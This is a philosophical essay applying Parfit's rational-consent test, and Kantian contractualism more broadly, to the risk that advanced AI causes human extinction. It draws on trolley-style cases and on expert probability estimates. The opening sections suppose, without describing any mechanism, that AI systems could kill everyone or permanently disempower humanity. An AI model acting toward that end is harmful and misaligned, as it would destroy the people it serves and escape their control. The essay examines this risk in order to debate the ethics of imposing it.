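# Parfit's rational-consent test and the risk of human extinction from AI

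## What it means to say that people could consent to a risk from AI

Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher at Oxford, held that it is wrong to treat people in ways to which they could not rationally consent. He applied this test to rescues, lies and thefts, but never to artificial intelligence. It is relevant to AI because several companies are building systems that some of their own leaders and researchers think might kill everyone. The companies continue partly because they expect very large benefits, and they have not asked the billions of people who would share the risk. To apply Parfit's test, we have to decide whether those people could rationally consent to the risk, and what "could" means here.

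Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned investors when it filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026 that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). It also acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern. Its legal purpose, according to the opening pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". In a letter to prospective shareholders, quoted in Ortutay's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026), the founders wrote that they started the company largely to help the world "realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers".

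Developers also cite competition as a reason to build AI. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. Nolan (2026) reported the remark in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, after a colleague of Marks, Jacob Coxon, had left in protest. Someone who points to benefits is comparing a world that has advanced AI with one that does not, whereas someone who points to rivals assumes the technology is coming anyway, so the public would be consenting only to a change in who builds it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, describe worried developers as stuck in a collective action problem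 and want governments to end it with a worldwide halt. If a halt is possible, the appeal to rivals is much weaker, and the case for going ahead has to rest on the benefits.

### How large experts think the risk is

The best-known survey of AI researchers asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, summarizes the 1,321 answers from 2023. The median was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority of respondents gave very large figures.

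Individual estimates from 2026 vary at least as much. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, adds about 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming nobody regulates AI or coordinates a slowdown.

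These estimates are weak. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is making a wild guess. The estimates also don't all cover the same event. Amodei's range is for something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilization, which might not kill everyone. This difference matters for consent because a person might accept some chance of living in a world that humans no longer control but refuse the same chance of being killed.

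Scher and colleagues think a precise estimate of the risk is unnecessary, because even 10% is unacceptable. They appeal to consistency, since societies insist on strict precautions, in the nuclear industry and elsewhere, against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would cause millions of times fewer deaths. This is a strong argument against complacency, but it does not quite settle the matter, because a developer can reply that no power station offers benefits on the scale that advanced AI might. Parfit's test might help us judge how much risk the benefits can excuse, but the answer depends heavily on what "consent" means.

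### Four things called consent

An unconscious woman arrives at a hospital with internal bleeding that will kill her within the hour unless a surgeon operates. Has she consented to the operation?

The unconscious woman has not actually consented. Philosophers disagree about what actual consent is. Some think it is an act of communication, such as saying yes or signing a form. Hurtig (2020), in *Consent and Normativity*, argues that it is a state of mind, since a clear-headed patient who is too paralyzed to speak can still agree to surgery. The woman has done neither. Even if she had consented, most writers would count her consent only if she was competent to decide, knew the relevant facts (including the likely payoffs and risks), and was not being coerced or manipulated. Even if AI developers did ask the public for consent, the knowledge condition would be hard to meet, because specialists'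 own estimates of the risk run from 0% to 100%.

Hypothetical consent is the consent she would give if the surgeon could wake her and ask. Saying that she would consent is a prediction about one particular woman, and it depends on her actual beliefs, including any mistaken ones. Most patients would say yes, but a Jehovah's Witness who thinks God forbids blood transfusions might refuse an operation that required one.

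Whether she could consent, in the sense of having a chance to refuse, is a different question. She had no such chance. She would have had one if the surgeon could have woken her, explained the operation and waited for an answer, whatever her answer was.

Finally, we can ask whether she would have sufficient reason to consent. A reason is sufficient if her reasons to do otherwise do not outweigh it, so that acting on it is rational, though it may not be required. She plainly has such a reason, because the operation would save her life and leave her with many good years. This is what Parfit means by rational consent in *What We Could Rationally Will* (2004), where "could rationally" is short for what people could rationally choose if they knew all the relevant facts. Whether she could rationally consent therefore does not depend on what she would actually say. On this definition, a Jehovah's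 Witness whose belief about God is false could rationally consent to a transfusion that she would in fact refuse. Many people will find it alarming for a surgeon to rely on this. Parfit grants that where an act affects only one person, the test may seem too paternalistic, and that we may think we should follow her choice even if it is irrational.

Hardly anyone outside the AI industry has actually consented to the risk from AI or had a chance to refuse it. Some of the world's eight billion people would certainly say no if asked, so a rule that required hypothetical consent from everyone would forbid AI development at any level of risk. It would also forbid many harmless things because, as Parfit points out, when an act affects several people there is often no option to which all of them would agree. Rational consent is the only one of the four kinds of consent that a developer could plausibly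 claim to have from everybody, and the developer could claim it without asking anyone.

That should make us suspicious, but it is harder than it looks to say what asking people would add. Hurtig argues that it adds nothing, at least directly. Suppose the balance of reasons is decisively against some act and a person consents to it anyway. If she doesn't see that the reasons are against it, she fails the knowledge condition for valid consent. If she sees this and consents regardless, she is irrational and fails the competence condition. Either way, her consent is invalid. And if the balance of reasons favored the act, her consent changed nothing. If this argument is right, only the reasons matter, and rational consent is the notion worth having.

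Hurtig assumes for simplicity that reasons always favor one option over the other, and this is the weak point. Parfit denies that they usually do so with any precision. On Parfit's view, people often have sufficient reason to choose either of two things, and then only their own choice can settle which they accept. It could well be rational either to accept or to refuse a gamble with everyone's life for the sake of great benefits. Hurtig also leaves consent an indirect role. People are often ignorant and only moderately altruistic, so institutions that make them obtain consent protect everyone else from their mistakes. That protection seems to be needed when AI developers judge on humanity's behalf that a risk is worth taking while having a financial stake in the result.

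### Kant's lying promise

Parfit took his test from a remark by Immanuel Kant. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant considers a man who borrows money by promising to repay it when he does not intend to. Kant writes that the lender "cannot possibly agree to my way of treating him".

Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill, two contemporary Kantians, take this to mean that the liar gives the lender no chance to refuse, since nobody can agree or object to a deception they do not know about. Parfit takes it to mean that the lender has decisive reasons to refuse, as when someone says "I cannot possibly consent to that proposal."

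Parfit admits that the example itself favors Korsgaard and O'Neill, because ignorance is usually what stops the victim of a lie from consenting. But Kant then gives attacks on people's freedom and property as clearer examples of the same wrong, and people generally know when they are being robbed. Kant also says that the lender cannot share the purpose of the act. Parfit thinks this would be an odd concern if all that mattered was letting the lender choose.

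Parfit also objects more directly that the chance-to-refuse reading makes innocent acts wrong. The surgeon gives the unconscious woman no chance to refuse. Or suppose you ask me whether Grey is a murderer. He is, but if I tell you, you will be unable to hide what you know, and Grey will kill you too. So I lie. You had no chance to refuse the lie, and you would have every reason to be grateful for it. These cases seem decisive against the claim that it is always wrong to deny people a chance to refuse. They are less of a problem for the more modest claim that denying it is wrong when one could easily have asked. That claim could still apply to AI companies, because the people they put at risk were able to answer when the companies decided to go ahead.

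The two readings lead to different complaints about AI. On Korsgaard and O'Neill's reading, developers wrong people if they give the public no say, even if the risk is worth taking. On Parfit's, whether developers wrong people depends on whether those people could rationally consent to the risk.

### Outcomes, constraints and agreement

Many economists and philosophers consider a gamble good if it has a high expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a company could put a drug into the water supply of a town of 1,000 people. The drug has a 99% chance of giving each resident five more years of life and a 1% chance of killing them all, which would take forty years from each. The expected value is 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 40 = 4.55 years per resident, or 4,550 years for the town, compared with zero for leaving the water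 alone.

Consequentialists hold that whether an act is right ultimately depends on how good the results are. An act consequentialist applies this to each act separately and normally goes by expected value when the results are uncertain. If no better option is available, they would put the drug in, but only if the chance of disaster is below one in nine, or about 11%. The gamble is worth taking at 5%, the median answer in the researchers' survey, but not at 16.2%, the mean. The numbers of years are invented, so we can't draw conclusions about AI itself from them, but a lot can evidently depend on how one summarizes the experts' answers.

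Other people will object that it is wrong for the company to drug a town. They believe in a deontological constraint, a moral limit on how we may treat people that holds even when breaking it would produce a better outcome. Someone who accepts a constraint against drugging people without their agreement will not drug the water, even though that means giving up the 4,550 years.

Contractualists ask which principles everyone could agree to, or could rationally choose for everyone to follow. A principle might, for example, allow a company to drug a town whenever the company calculates that the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms. The residents might have good reason to insist on a vote first, or they might have sufficient reason to accept the principle as it stands. Contractualism can therefore end up close to a constraint or close to expected value, depending on what reasons people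 have.

Parfit thought that the rational-consent test, in its best form, leads to the same principles as rule consequentialism, which judges acts by the principles whose general acceptance would make things go best. A rule consequentialist might well forbid the drug even at 1%, because companies free to act on their own calculations would often get them wrong. Parfit presented both the test and this argument in his Tanner Lectures at Berkeley on November 4 to 6, 2002. He developed them at much greater length in *On What Matters*, whose first two volumes appeared in 2011 and the third in 2017.

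If Kantians and consequentialists arrive at the same principles, the consent test may be a less independent check on AI developers than it sounds. We therefore need to know whether everyone who bears the risk of extinction from AI would have sufficient reason to accept it, as Parfit's test requires. If they would, we also need to know whether the test still rules out anything that a calculation of expected value would allow.

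## How Parfit's Consent Principle works

Parfit reached his principle by elimination. He first considered two simpler rules about consent, and found that both condemn acts that are plainly right.

### Two rules that condemn too much

On Parfit's reading, Korsgaard and O'Neill accept the Choice-Giving Principle, under which it is wrong to deny people the opportunity to choose how we treat them. This covers far more than lies and threats. Someone who makes plans that affect you without telling you has given you no choice, even if they haven't deceived or coerced you. But the principle is too lenient when we can't give someone a choice. Suppose your brother is at sea, out of reach, and you are deciding whether to sell his piano. You can neither give him a choice nor deny him one, so selling it doesn't break the principle, even if you know he would be furious.

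The Veto Principle closes this gap by making it wrong to treat people in any way they do not consent to, or would not consent to if they had the opportunity. Your brother would not consent, so it would be wrong to remove the piano.

Parfit thinks both rules are clearly false, and his main example is a case he calls Earthquake. Slowly collapsing wreckage has trapped you and a stranger, Black. Rescuers can save either Black's life or your leg. If they save Black's life without your consent, they break the Veto Principle, yet it is hard to believe that they do anything wrong. Saving your leg would also break it, because Black would surely refuse to die for that, so the principle implies that whatever they do is wrong. The Choice-Giving Principle also fails, because the rescuers can't let both of you decide.

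More ordinary cases also count against the Veto Principle. You may marry the person someone else loves, or advise a publisher to turn down a book, without the permission of the person you disappoint. A defender of the principle could reply that these people never had a claim to a say, and that a veto should cover only what belongs to a person, such as her body and her property. This narrower rule is more attractive than the one Parfit attacks, and it would even give the right answer in Earthquake, since the rescuers don't touch your leg. But it would forbid taxing people who object, and Parfit points out that most of us would vote for a law that forces everyone to pay.

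### What the principle asks

Parfit's replacement is the test of rational consent, which he calls the Rational Consent Principle in the lectures, or the Consent Principle for short. He kept it in *On What Matters*. *Parfit, Humanity and Consent* (2011), a post on a blog about Kant, notes that chapters 8 to 11 of the book mirror the first lecture. The later wording is more explicit about what consent is. *Parfit, Humanity and Consent (III)* (2011) quotes a draft that refers to consent "in the act-affecting sense".

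People can consent or refuse in a declarative sense or an act-affecting sense. A robbery victim can refuse in the declarative sense by protesting, even if the robber carries on. She refuses in the act-affecting sense only if her refusal stops him. Parfit wants to know what people could choose if their choice settled the matter. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in *The Superfluity of Hypothetical Consent* (2010), a blog post on chapter 8 of the book, adds that this kind of consent is an attitude and not a speech act. Someone with a gun to her head has an excellent reason to say "yes, take it", but she would not let the robber take her money if she could really decide.

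To apply the principle, we consider separately each person an act would affect. We imagine that she knows the facts and can decide whether the act goes ahead, and we ask whether she would have sufficient reason to allow it. If even one person would lack sufficient reason, the act is wrong.

In Earthquake, Parfit thinks you would have sufficient reason to choose either way. You could rationally save your leg, since that would be much better for you, or save Black, since you could regard her well-being as mattering as much as yours and dying is much worse than losing a leg. Black could rationally choose to save her own life, but if she is young and can expect a good life, she could not rationally give it up to save your leg. Saving Black is therefore the only act to which both of you could rationally consent, and the principle requires it whether or not you actually consent.

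### The view of reasons that the principle needs

This result depends on your having sufficient reason to give up a leg for a stranger, and you would have no such reason on many theories of rationality.

According to the Self-interest Theory, or rational egoism, each of us has most reason to do whatever would be best for ourselves. You would be worse off without the leg, so you could not rationally consent to our saving Black, and Black could not rationally consent to our saving your leg. The Consent Principle would then make every option wrong. Desire-based theories, on which our reasons come from our present desires or aims, have the same result whenever each of you wants to be the one we help. People's interests and aims conflict constantly, so Parfit concludes that anyone who holds either theory has to give up the Consent Principle.

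Parfit calls his own theory a wide value-based view. On this view, reasons come from facts about what is worth achieving or doing, whether or not we want it. We have strong reasons to care about our own well-being, and reasons to care as much about some other things, including the well-being of others. There are often no precise truths about how these reasons compare, so we often have sufficient reason to do either what would be best from our own point of view or what would be impartially best. In *On What Matters*, Parfit imagines that you could either save yourself from an injury or save the life of a stranger in a distant land. He thinks you could rationally do either, whether you would lose one finger or both legs.

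This resembles the view of Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, who thought we always have sufficient reason both to do what is best for ourselves and to do what would benefit people most. Parfit disagrees that this is always true. Suikkanen (2009) explains in *Introduction*, an overview of a 2007 draft of the book, that Parfit thinks we can compare the two kinds of reason, and that self-interested reasons are sometimes weaker. A further theory, rationalist utilitarianism, holds that we always have most reason to do whatever would benefit people most, so it leaves us no choice. The table applies each theory to Earthquake.

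| Theory of reasons | You accept losing your leg to save Black | Black accepts dying to save your leg | Acts that pass the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest Theory | Irrational | Irrational | None |
| Desire-based theory, if each of you wants our help | Irrational | Irrational | None |
| Rationalist utilitarianism | Rationally required | Irrational | Saving Black |
| Sidgwick's view | Rational but optional | Irrational | Saving Black |
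| Parfit's wide value-based view | Rational but optional | Irrational | Saving Black |

The principle requires only that people have sufficient reason to accept serious losses when others would otherwise lose much more, not that every detail of Parfit's view be right. Parfit's version is the most believable of the theories that meet this requirement. On Sidgwick's view, you could rationally refuse to lose a fingernail to save a million lives, and on rationalist utilitarianism, it would be irrational to save your own leg if others would lose more as a result.

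Parfit rejects the first two theories, and his case against the Self-interest Theory is strong. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, recounts an example in which Parfit chooses a painful death to save several other people. He knows all the facts and is thinking clearly, and he would not have been haunted by remorse if he had lived. It is hard to say what is irrational about his choice, except that it is bad for him. Parfit also argues that the theory is unstable. Egoists think it irrational to prefer a small benefit now over a much larger one later, because a pain feels just as bad whenever it comes. But a pain also feels just as bad whoever has it, and egoists don't think it irrational to prefer a small benefit for oneself over a much larger one for someone else. Chappell reports that philosophers now overwhelmingly reject egoism.

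Desire-based theories have many more defenders. Parfit objects to them by imagining a man who does not care about his future agony. If reasons come from present desires, this man may have no reason to avoid the agony, which seems absurd. Chappell discusses a reply by David Sobel, who suggests that a reason you will have later can give you a reason now. The man will certainly want the agony to stop once it starts, so he has a reason now to prevent it. Chappell answers that the man still has no reason to *want* to avoid it.

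The Consent Principle might survive even if desire-based theorists are right about where reasons come from. Michael Smith, whose argument Suikkanen summarizes, thinks a desire-based theory could use a few weak requirements of rationality to derive the substantial reasons that Parfit takes as basic. If this works, you might have sufficient reason to give up your leg under Smith's theory too. Parfit could then keep his verdict in Earthquake, although he would be wrong about the foundations of rational consent.

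### One life against five

In Earthquake, the choice is between saving one person's life and saving another's leg. Parfit then considers choices between one life and five, in cases that differ only in how the one person dies. In each case, a woman called White will die if we save five strangers of about her age, and none of the six is responsible for the danger.

In Lifeboat, White is on one rock and five people are on another. The tide is rising, and we have time to take a lifeboat to only one of the rocks. We take it to the five.

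In Tunnel, a runaway train is heading for a tunnel where it would kill five people. We can switch the points to send it into another tunnel, but a person named White is in that one.

In Bridge, there is no other tunnel. White is standing on a trap-door in a bridge above the track. We can save the five only by opening the trap-door by remote control, so that she falls in front of the train and triggers its automatic brake.

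Almost everyone who has considered these cases thinks we may save the five in Lifeboat, and most think we may redirect the train in Tunnel. Most of those people think we may not kill White in Bridge as a means of saving the others.

Parfit asks what White could rationally choose. If she controlled the lifeboat, she could rationally save herself, but she could also rationally send it to the five, so she could rationally consent to our sending it there. In Tunnel, she could rationally switch the points, since death under a train is no worse for her than drowning. In Bridge, she could rationally jump. Parfit argues that if she could rationally kill herself to save the five, she could rationally consent to our killing her to save them. The Consent Principle therefore permits us to save the five in all three cases, even if White would in fact refuse.

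Parfit does not conclude that we ought to open the trap-door. He says that the common view of Bridge may be justified, but that its defenders can't appeal to the Consent Principle. He thinks they can't appeal to Kant's separate ban on treating people merely as a means either, though others read that ban differently. Pauline Kleingeld, for example, ties it to actual consent.

If killing White is wrong, some other principle has to explain why. Parfit suggests the Harm Principle, on which it is wrong to harm people without their consent unless this is the only way to achieve some good aim and the harm is not out of proportion to that aim. Most people would accept such an exception where a nuclear power station is about to explode and you can save a million people only by killing one innocent person. Judith Thomson would not, since she holds that each of us has an absolute right not to be killed.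 But even she thinks you may bruise one person's leg to save another's life. By the Harm Principle, whether the killing in Bridge is wrong depends on whether one death is too much to impose to save five lives, and people will disagree about that.

### Could White rationally refuse to let us kill her?

On Parfit's view, she could rationally refuse, since she could rationally save herself. His critics need the stronger claim that she would be rationally required to refuse. If they are right, the Consent Principle condemns opening the trap-door after all, and protects people against anyone who would kill them for the greater good.

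We can't object just that White would lose her life, because she also loses it in Lifeboat. If that gave her a decisive reason to refuse, she could not rationally consent to our saving the five in Lifeboat either.

A critic might say instead that it is worse to die as a means than as a side effect. Parfit thinks White has no reason to care about this difference. If anything, he thinks, she should prefer to die as a means, since her death would then at least do some good. That seems right, because in Bridge she saves the five, whereas in Tunnel they would have been just as safe if she had stayed at home.

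Parfit does not let White refuse on the ground that killing her would be wrong. When we apply the principle, we ask what people could choose, setting aside their beliefs about which acts are wrong. This restriction is reasonable, because otherwise we would have to know whether an act is wrong before we could use the test to find out. But it also prevents White from objecting that her life is hers and we have no right to take it, even if that is her real objection.

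A better objection is that White would give her life by jumping, whereas we would take it by opening the trap-door without asking her. Parfit responds by imagining that White has the power to decide what we do, so that in the thought experiment she does give her life. But she has no such power on the actual bridge. Parfit agrees that actual consent is often morally important, and at one point he restates the principle in terms of unconditional consent that people could rationally give in advance. This concession addresses a different question, however, and doesn't show that White lacks sufficient reason to accept her death.

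Susan Wolf, who commented on the lectures, has a more general worry. According to Kirchin (2017), in *Reading Parfit*, she thinks Parfit loses much of what is valuable in rival moral theories by trying to unite them, because their differences are essential to them. Suikkanen reports that she also doubts that Parfit's version of Kant is authentic. A Kantian who shares these doubts could say that Parfit uses White's power to choose only as a device for weighing reasons, when he should have respected it. According to Kirchin, Parfit's general response to critics who found him too consequentialist was that the best versions of the rival theories give more weight to effects than many people acknowledge. This will not satisfy someone who thinks that White's own decision is what counts. On the narrower question of White's reasons, however, Parfit has the stronger argument.

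### Why an act consequentialist can accept the principle

In *On What Matters*, Parfit argues that the Consent Principle may support consequentialism, though the two seem opposed because an act fails the principle if even one person could not rationally accept it. He imagines an act utilitarian, who thinks that we ought always to do whatever would benefit people most. As *The Superfluity of Hypothetical Consent* reports, this utilitarian claims that the acts everyone could rationally accept are exactly those that benefit people most overall. If this were true, Parfit says, it would give us a further reason to believe that morality requires these acts.

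One way to reconstruct the reasoning behind this claim is to compare the act that would benefit people more in total than any other with some alternative. At least one person must do worse under the alternative, because otherwise its total would be no lower. That person has a personal reason to prefer the best act, and an impartial reason too, since it does more good. If she has no other reasons, nothing counts in favor of the alternative and she could not rationally consent to it, so only the best act can pass.

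We still need to show that the best act always passes, meaning that everyone who loses by it could rationally accept the loss. On Sidgwick's view they always could, because we always have sufficient reason to do what would benefit people most. The Consent Principle would then require exactly what act utilitarianism requires. Parfit says only that we *often* have sufficient reason to do what is impartially best, so on his view the principle and act utilitarianism agree only in part.

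In Bridge, the five will die if we keep the trap-door shut. Parfit says it is not clear that they could rationally consent to that on nonmoral grounds. If they could not, opening the trap-door is the only act to which all six people could rationally consent, so the Consent Principle requires us to kill White. Parfit admits that many of us would find this hard to believe.

An AI developer could use the same argument, though Parfit never suggested it. The developer would have to show that going ahead would benefit people most, and that those who lose by it could rationally accept what happens to them. If the developer showed both, people who objected would be in White's position, and the principle would not support their objection.

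### What the principle still forbids

The Consent Principle forbids us to impose a great burden on one person for a smaller gain to another, as we would if we let Black die to save your leg. It also rules out most robbery and coercion. Parfit grants that if a robber is much poorer than his victim, she might rationally share his aim and be willing to give him the money, but he suggests that she could not rationally consent to being forced to give it.

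Act utilitarians condemn most of these acts too. They disagree with the Consent Principle when an act does the most good but one of the losers could not rationally accept it. Suppose we could either save a woman's life, giving her forty more years, or give half a million people one extra hour each. The hours total about 57 years, so a utilitarian who simply adds up the benefits would let the woman die. It is doubtful that she could rationally consent to this, because she would lose forty years of life and nobody else would gain anything they would notice.

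If the extra hours really make for the better outcome, the argument in the reconstruction also applies to the half a million people. Each would lose an hour if we saved the woman, and the outcome would be worse overall, so they could not rationally consent to our saving her. No act would then pass the test, which is also why the Veto Principle failed in Earthquake. Suikkanen points out that the Consent Principle works only if most situations include some option that everybody has strong enough reasons to accept.

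Parfit could avoid this problem in at least two ways. He could deny that the outcome is better if we save the hours instead of the woman. According to Chappell, he favored giving extra weight to the well-being of people who are worse off, and the woman who dies early is much worse off than those who miss an hour. But then a consequentialist who ranks outcomes as Parfit does would also save the woman, so the two would no longer disagree. Parfit could also say that people have reasons that a ranking of outcomes leaves out. He thinks that some things are worth doing for their own sake, and you might have sufficient reason to give up an hour for a stranger's life, whatever the total benefit. Then everyone could consent to our saving the woman, and the principle would require it even where letting her die would produce the greater total benefit. So the Consent Principle can constrain consequentialists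 without condemning every option only if it relies on reasons that their ranking of outcomes does not capture. Parfit's view allows for such reasons, but his main examples don't depend on them.

### How much the principle demands of us

In the original Earthquake, the rescuers lose nothing by saving Black. Parfit then changes the case so that you must choose between saving Black's life and saving your own leg. Black could not rationally choose your leg over her life if the choice were hers, so it is not clear that she could consent to your choosing it. If she couldn't, the principle implies that saving your leg would be wrong. In another version, the leg belongs to your child, and the principle may imply that you ought to let your child lose it. Parfit expects us to find both results hard to believe.

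In *On What Matters*, Parfit adds an everyday case. You could spend $200 on an evening's entertainment or give it to an aid agency that would use it to save a poor person in a distant land from death, blindness or another great harm. That person could hardly consent to your going out for the evening. If you faced the same choice next week, someone else could object for the same reason.

Parfit's principle is far removed from the example of lying promises, and *Parfit, Humanity and Consent (II)* (2011), which discusses an intermediate draft, objects that he doesn't explain how he got from one to the other. The link seems to be that the need for other people's consent can require us to act as well as limit what we may do to them. If someone could not rationally agree to our neglecting her, we wrong her by doing nothing.

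The principle also fits awkwardly with Parfit's view of reasons, on which you have sufficient reason to save your own leg. If the principle makes this wrong, you can rationally do what you ought not to do. Parfit allows that this sometimes happens, but he thinks it would undermine morality if we often had *decisive* reasons to act wrongly.

In the lectures, Parfit responds to this problem by weakening the principle. He suggests that if people could not rationally consent to an act, this might count strongly against the act without being decisive. A parent's special obligation to protect her child could then outweigh her reason to save Black, and there might be limits to how much anyone must sacrifice for others. The weaker principle is easier to believe, but it rules out much less, because someone who treats people in ways to which they could not rationally consent may now claim that other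 considerations justify it.

### Whether consent does any work

A skeptic might say that our judgments about rational consent just restate our moral judgments. On this view, we think White could rationally accept her death in Lifeboat because we already think we should save the five. If so, the principle is trivial.

Parfit answers by pointing to Bridge. People who think that White could rationally consent in Tunnel should admit that she could also rationally consent in Bridge, even if they think it wrong to open the trap-door. Their beliefs about rational consent then fail to support their moral beliefs, so the two kinds of belief cannot be the same. This is a good reply, but it takes away one of the principle's attractions, because the case that shows the principle is not trivial is also one in which most people think it gives the wrong answer, or no answer.

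Another objection is that the principle is true but superfluous. Black can't rationally consent to our saving your leg because she would die, whereas you would lose only a leg if we saved her instead. Those facts seem enough to explain why we ought to save her, so adding that she could not rationally consent seems redundant.

Parfit considered this objection in chapter 8, and his act utilitarian was part of the reply. He argued that if everyone could rationally consent only to the acts that benefit people most, this would give us an additional reason to do those acts, so the Consent Principle would not be redundant.

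Chappell thinks this is a mistake. In *The Superfluity of Hypothetical Consent* he argues that the benefit to people gives us the reason to act, and that rational consent may only be evidence that an act benefits people most, rather than a further reason. His charge of double counting is most damaging to a utilitarian who starts from the belief that an act is right because it benefits people most, infers that everyone could rationally consent to it, and then cites their consent as further support. To avoid the charge, Parfit would have to show that facts about consent help to *make* acts right or wrong. Chappell grants that this position is defensible, and takes it to be the basic idea behind T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, but he finds no argument for it in Parfit's chapter.

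A commenter on the post suggested that Parfit could reply that we show respect for people when we treat them only in ways they could rationally accept, and that this respect is a reason in its own right. Chappell agreed that this would be a reasonable argument. The suggestion is plausible when nobody can ask the person concerned, as with the unconscious patient, but much less so in Bridge, where White may be shouting at us to stop.

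Chappell's objection seems right about the individual cases. We could delete every reference to consent from Earthquake and still have all the reasons we need to save Black. Parfit says that the principle matters most when we must choose between many possible acts that would significantly affect many people whose interests conflict. Applying it there could at least make us consider the act from each person's position, instead of only adding up the benefits and harms. But if Chappell is right, an AI company would add nothing to its case by saying that the public could rationally consent to the risk, because it would first have to show that each person has sufficient reason to accept the risk, and its case would consist entirely of those reasons.

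Parfit did not think that the Consent Principle could be the supreme principle of morality. In *On What Matters*, he concluded that some acts are wrong even though everyone could rationally consent to them. Suikkanen notes that the wrongness of mistreating animals has little to do with anyone's consent. Kant advised people to judge acts by his Formula of Universal Law instead, and Parfit took up that formula in his second lecture. In Bridge, we would then ask whether everyone could rationally choose to live in a world where people may drop one another through trap-doors whenever that would save more lives, and not only whether White and the five could accept what we do to them today.

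## The argument from Kantian contractualism to rule consequentialism

Kant's Formula of Universal Law tells us to act only on maxims, or personal policies, that we could will everyone to adopt. McNaughton and Rawling (2014), in *Parfit's 'Triple Theory' and its Troubles*, explain why making a lying promise to get money fails this test. If everyone made such promises, nobody would trust a promise, so there would be nothing to gain by lying. Parfit thought that Kant's formula fails as it stands, but that a revised version might be "the supreme principle of morality" (quoted in Nebel 2012, *A Counterexample to Parfit's Rule Consequentialism*). He also argued that anyone who accepts the revised version should accept rule consequentialism.

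### From acts to principles

Parfit's first revision is to test principles about kinds of acts instead of maxims. In *Responses*, his 2017 replies to critics, he imagines an egoist whose only policy is to do whatever is best for himself. The egoist saves a drowning child because he hopes for a reward. The rescue isn't wrong, even though his policy is bad. Testing maxims can also rule out what McNaughton and Rawling, using an example from Parfit, call a laudable goal. The maxim of giving more to charity than the average fails because not everyone can do it.

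The other revision concerns whose will counts. Kant asks what the person acting could will, and Parfit objects that powerful people could will that everyone act as they do, even when they treat others badly. Rich people who give nothing to the poor could will that everyone do the same, since the poor have nothing to give them. Many men could will that everyone treat women as inferior.

Thomas Nagel suggests that we imagine being in everyone's position. This is hard to do, and John Rawls objects that if we think of all those lives as our own, we may forget that a benefit to one person does not compensate another for a burden. Rawls instead asks us to imagine not knowing who we are. Under T. M. Scanlon's simpler proposal, we leave people as they are and ask what all of them, including women and the poor, could will. Parfit adopts this proposal but doubts that Kant meant it, since Kant states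 his formula nearly twenty times without referring to what everyone could will.

Parfit also has people choose principles for everyone to accept, rather than acts for everyone to do. If an act were wrong unless everyone could will that everyone do it, Kant would have acted wrongly by having no children. But people could easily choose a principle that permits childlessness.

Choosing a principle affects more people than consenting to a single act. A woman might generously accept a smaller share so that a stranger could have more. But Parfit thinks she could not rationally choose a principle that gives all women smaller shares, because she has no reason to want other women to have less, and it isn't generous to give away what would have been theirs. Similarly, in Bridge, White might be willing to give her own life for the five. But if she chose a principle that permits opening the trap-door,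 she would also be deciding what may happen to everyone else who ever stands on one.

### Why Parfit rejects bargaining and the veil of ignorance

Many contractualists imagine people trying to agree on moral principles. If they fail, nobody accepts any, which would be bad for almost everyone, so they all have reason to compromise. Parfit objects that some people would have less reason to compromise than others. Those with more resources or greater abilities could look after themselves better in a world without morality, so they could hold out for principles that favor them. For example, the rich would lose nothing if people failed to agree on how much the rich should give to the poor. A company that controlled a powerful technology would presumably have the same advantage over everyone else.

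Some philosophers accept this result. On David Gauthier's view, as Parfit describes it, injuring or killing people would not be wrong if we would have been no worse off had they never existed. Parfit sides with Rawls, who thought that a person's power to make threats has nothing to do with justice.

Rawls removes this power by putting the choosers behind a "veil of ignorance", where they know nothing about themselves or their circumstances. They choose in their own interests, but they can't favor themselves because they don't know who they are. Rawls admits that if they assumed an equal chance of being anyone, they could rationally choose the principle that maximizes average well-being. This is a utilitarian principle, and Rawls wanted an alternative to utilitarianism. He therefore says that the choosers know nothing about the probabilities, and argues that they should make the worst possible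 outcome as good as they can.

Parfit thinks Rawls's argument goes badly wrong. Suppose we can use scarce medical resources so that either Green lives to 25 and a thousand other people live to 80, or Green lives to 26 and the others live to 30. On Rawls's argument, we should choose the second option, which gives Green one more year and takes 50 years from each of the others. Rawls agreed that his argument is too extreme for such questions, and applied it only to the basic structure of society. Parfit also sees no independent reason to stop the choosers from assuming that they have an equal chance of being anyone, since people who assume this are just as impartial as people who assume nothing about their chances. If Rawls rejects this assumption only because it leads to utilitarianism, his theory gives us no argument against utilitarianism.

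The veil also defeats one of the main purposes of contractualism, which is to protect people from great burdens imposed on them for a larger total benefit. Someone who doesn't know that she will bear the burden might well accept the risk. Parfit compares the veil to a "frontal lobotomy" because it suppresses disagreements instead of resolving them. He wants principles that people could choose even if they know they are among the losers.

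### The Kantian Contractualist Formula

Under the Kantian Contractualist Formula, we ought to follow whichever principles every person could rationally choose for everyone to accept. To apply it, we imagine, for each person separately, that she alone decides which principles everyone will accept, and that she knows all the relevant facts, including who she is and how each principle would affect her. We then ask which principles every person would have sufficient reason to choose in that position. Since nobody needs anyone else's agreement, nobody can gain by making threats.

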